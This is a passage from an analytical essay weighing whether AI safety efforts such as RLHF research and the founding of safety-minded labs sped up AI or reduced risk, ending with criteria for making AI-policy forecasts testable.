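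Microsoft's Bing Chat provided another comparison in early 2023. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained an early version, known as Sydney, on chat transcripts without RLHF, and he considered the result too erratic to sell. If he was right, Bing Chat needed RLHF to be a viable product. But he based his account of the training on another forum member's guess, and a rushed release could also explain the erratic behaviour.

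Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway applies to the benefits of his work as well as the harms. If another lab would have developed it a year later, his work added only one year of faster commercial progress and one year of safety research on systems that use it. A commenter concluded that the work must have been neutral, but Christiano objected that doing something sooner, or differently, can matter a lot. He is right, so his original argument can't show by itself whether the work helped or harmed.

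Later research supports part of his original case. Once RLHF was in wide use, researchers could study its failures in real systems, and they found many. He had hoped for this, though finding flaws reduces risk only if developers fix them or use the method more carefully.

We can't tell from this evidence whether RLHF research reduced risk. It fairly clearly sped AI up, since even Christiano thinks it did so slightly. On the small model's equally weighted risk index, speeding up progress by 0.3% would be worthwhile if the research also increased safety research by more than 0.3%. That seems easy to achieve in a field as small as AI safety was in 2018, but nobody has estimated the increase.

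### Labs founded out of concern for safety

Starting a lab is a much larger intervention than developing a training method. Schmied writes in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The part that safety concerns played varied between labs. DeepMind's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on existential risk. Its founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 with the stated aim of developing AI to benefit humanity. Two years later it received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. Safety played the most direct part at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei,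 had managed Christiano and persuaded him to test RLHF with real human feedback. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round.

These facts show that concern about AI helped to create or fund the labs, but the labs might have existed without it, since all three also attracted people who simply wanted to build powerful AI.

The case that the labs increased competition is strongest for OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing general AI could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to succeeding first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Four years later, in Habryka's view, ChatGPT set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft.

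Google might have started that race anyway. It had already invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had trained large models. But Christiano, replying to Habryka, also mentioned Google's early decision not to expand its language models aggressively, which suggests that it might have waited longer without OpenAI, though nobody knows how much longer. Christiano warned against crediting the whole AI boom to each of its causes, because OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising success of transformers can't each explain most of it.

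Deciding what counts as an effect of safety concern is also hard. Christiano points out that Alec Radford developed generative pre-training, the basis of the GPT models, at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment. Generative pre-training would therefore count as an effect of founding OpenAI but not of safety research, and it probably affected the pace of AI far more than RLHF did.

Defenders of the labs argue that cautious developers at the frontier can improve how the whole industry behaves, and there is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The order fits the idea that Anthropic influenced its rivals, but the British government had also asked leading companies to publish safety policies before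 its AI summit in November 2023. Publishing a policy also doesn't show that a company follows it or that it reduces risk.

Anthropic has taken the lead, which Schmied thinks has "somewhat falsified" the earlier worry that safety-minded labs would slow themselves down and lose their influence to careless rivals. This supports the claim that a safety-minded lab can stay influential, but it also means that such a lab now helps set the pace for everyone else.

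The effect of an additional lab on the risk depends on conditions that nobody measured when these labs began. In Gan's race model, a fourth lab can make the others race much harder, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams sometimes lower the risk. Founding the labs almost certainly sped up AI progress and may well have improved safety practices. Whether it reduced the danger is the least certain result of the three cases, and the founders left no predictions that anyone could now check.

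### What a fair test would need

Predictions about the effects of AI policies are often too vague to score. The following table compares four of those above.

| Prediction | Variable | Date | Compared with | Recorded beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen: the gap in chip performance will grow | Chip performance, with no unit for the gap | None | The world's best chips | Yes |
| Critics: the controls will strengthen Chinese chip design | No specific measure | "Longer term" | China without the controls | Yes |
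| RAND: Chinese models will match American ones | Model capabilities | End of 2025 | American models | Yes |
| Habryka: RLHF will help to commercialise AI | No specific measure | None | None | Partly, from memory |

Habryka recalled that he had argued for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI, and that Christiano had doubted the effect would be so large. He may well have been right, but he said he might be misremembering the details. Dated posts with numerical forecasts would have settled what each of them had expected.

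A variable needs a specified unit, because the same gap can grow in one unit and stay constant in another. Suppose the best American chips double in performance every year and the best Chinese chips stay four years behind. If the American chips score 16 this year and the Chinese chips score 1, next year's scores will be 32 and 2. The difference doubles from 15 to 30, but the ratio stays at 16 and the lag stays at four years. This could soon matter for Allen's prediction, because Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

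The choice of measure can also hide an effect completely. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid Chinese model developers nothing. Measuring American reliance on Chinese AI by those developers' revenue would have missed both companies.

The critics' prediction about the controls can never be proven wrong if they don't say when the longer term ends. A forecast should give at least two dates if its author expects the direction of the effect to change. For example, the critics could have predicted that Chinese chip designers would be further behind Nvidia in 2024 than in 2022, but closer in 2030.

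The hardest requirement is a comparison with what would have happened without the intervention. RAND compared China with the United States, which can show which country is ahead but not what effect the export controls had. Forecasters can approximate this comparison by publishing two predictions before a government decides, one for each possible choice. The Council on Foreign Relations did half of this when it estimated how much compute three million H200s would add. Only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked directly. If forecasters get many of those right, we have more reason to trust their forecasts for the policies that governments rejected.

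A fair test also has to include forgotten predictions. People keep discussing RLHF and the founding of OpenAI because the results were dramatic, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often safety work backfires. For that, someone would have to list interventions before knowing their results and follow all of them, including the ones that seemed to do nothing.

A good place to start would be the restrictions on remote access to American chips that the US proposed in November 2026. Before they take effect, forecasters could publish estimates of how much compute Chinese companies will have at the end of 2027 and 2029, with and without the restrictions, counting both owned and rented chips.
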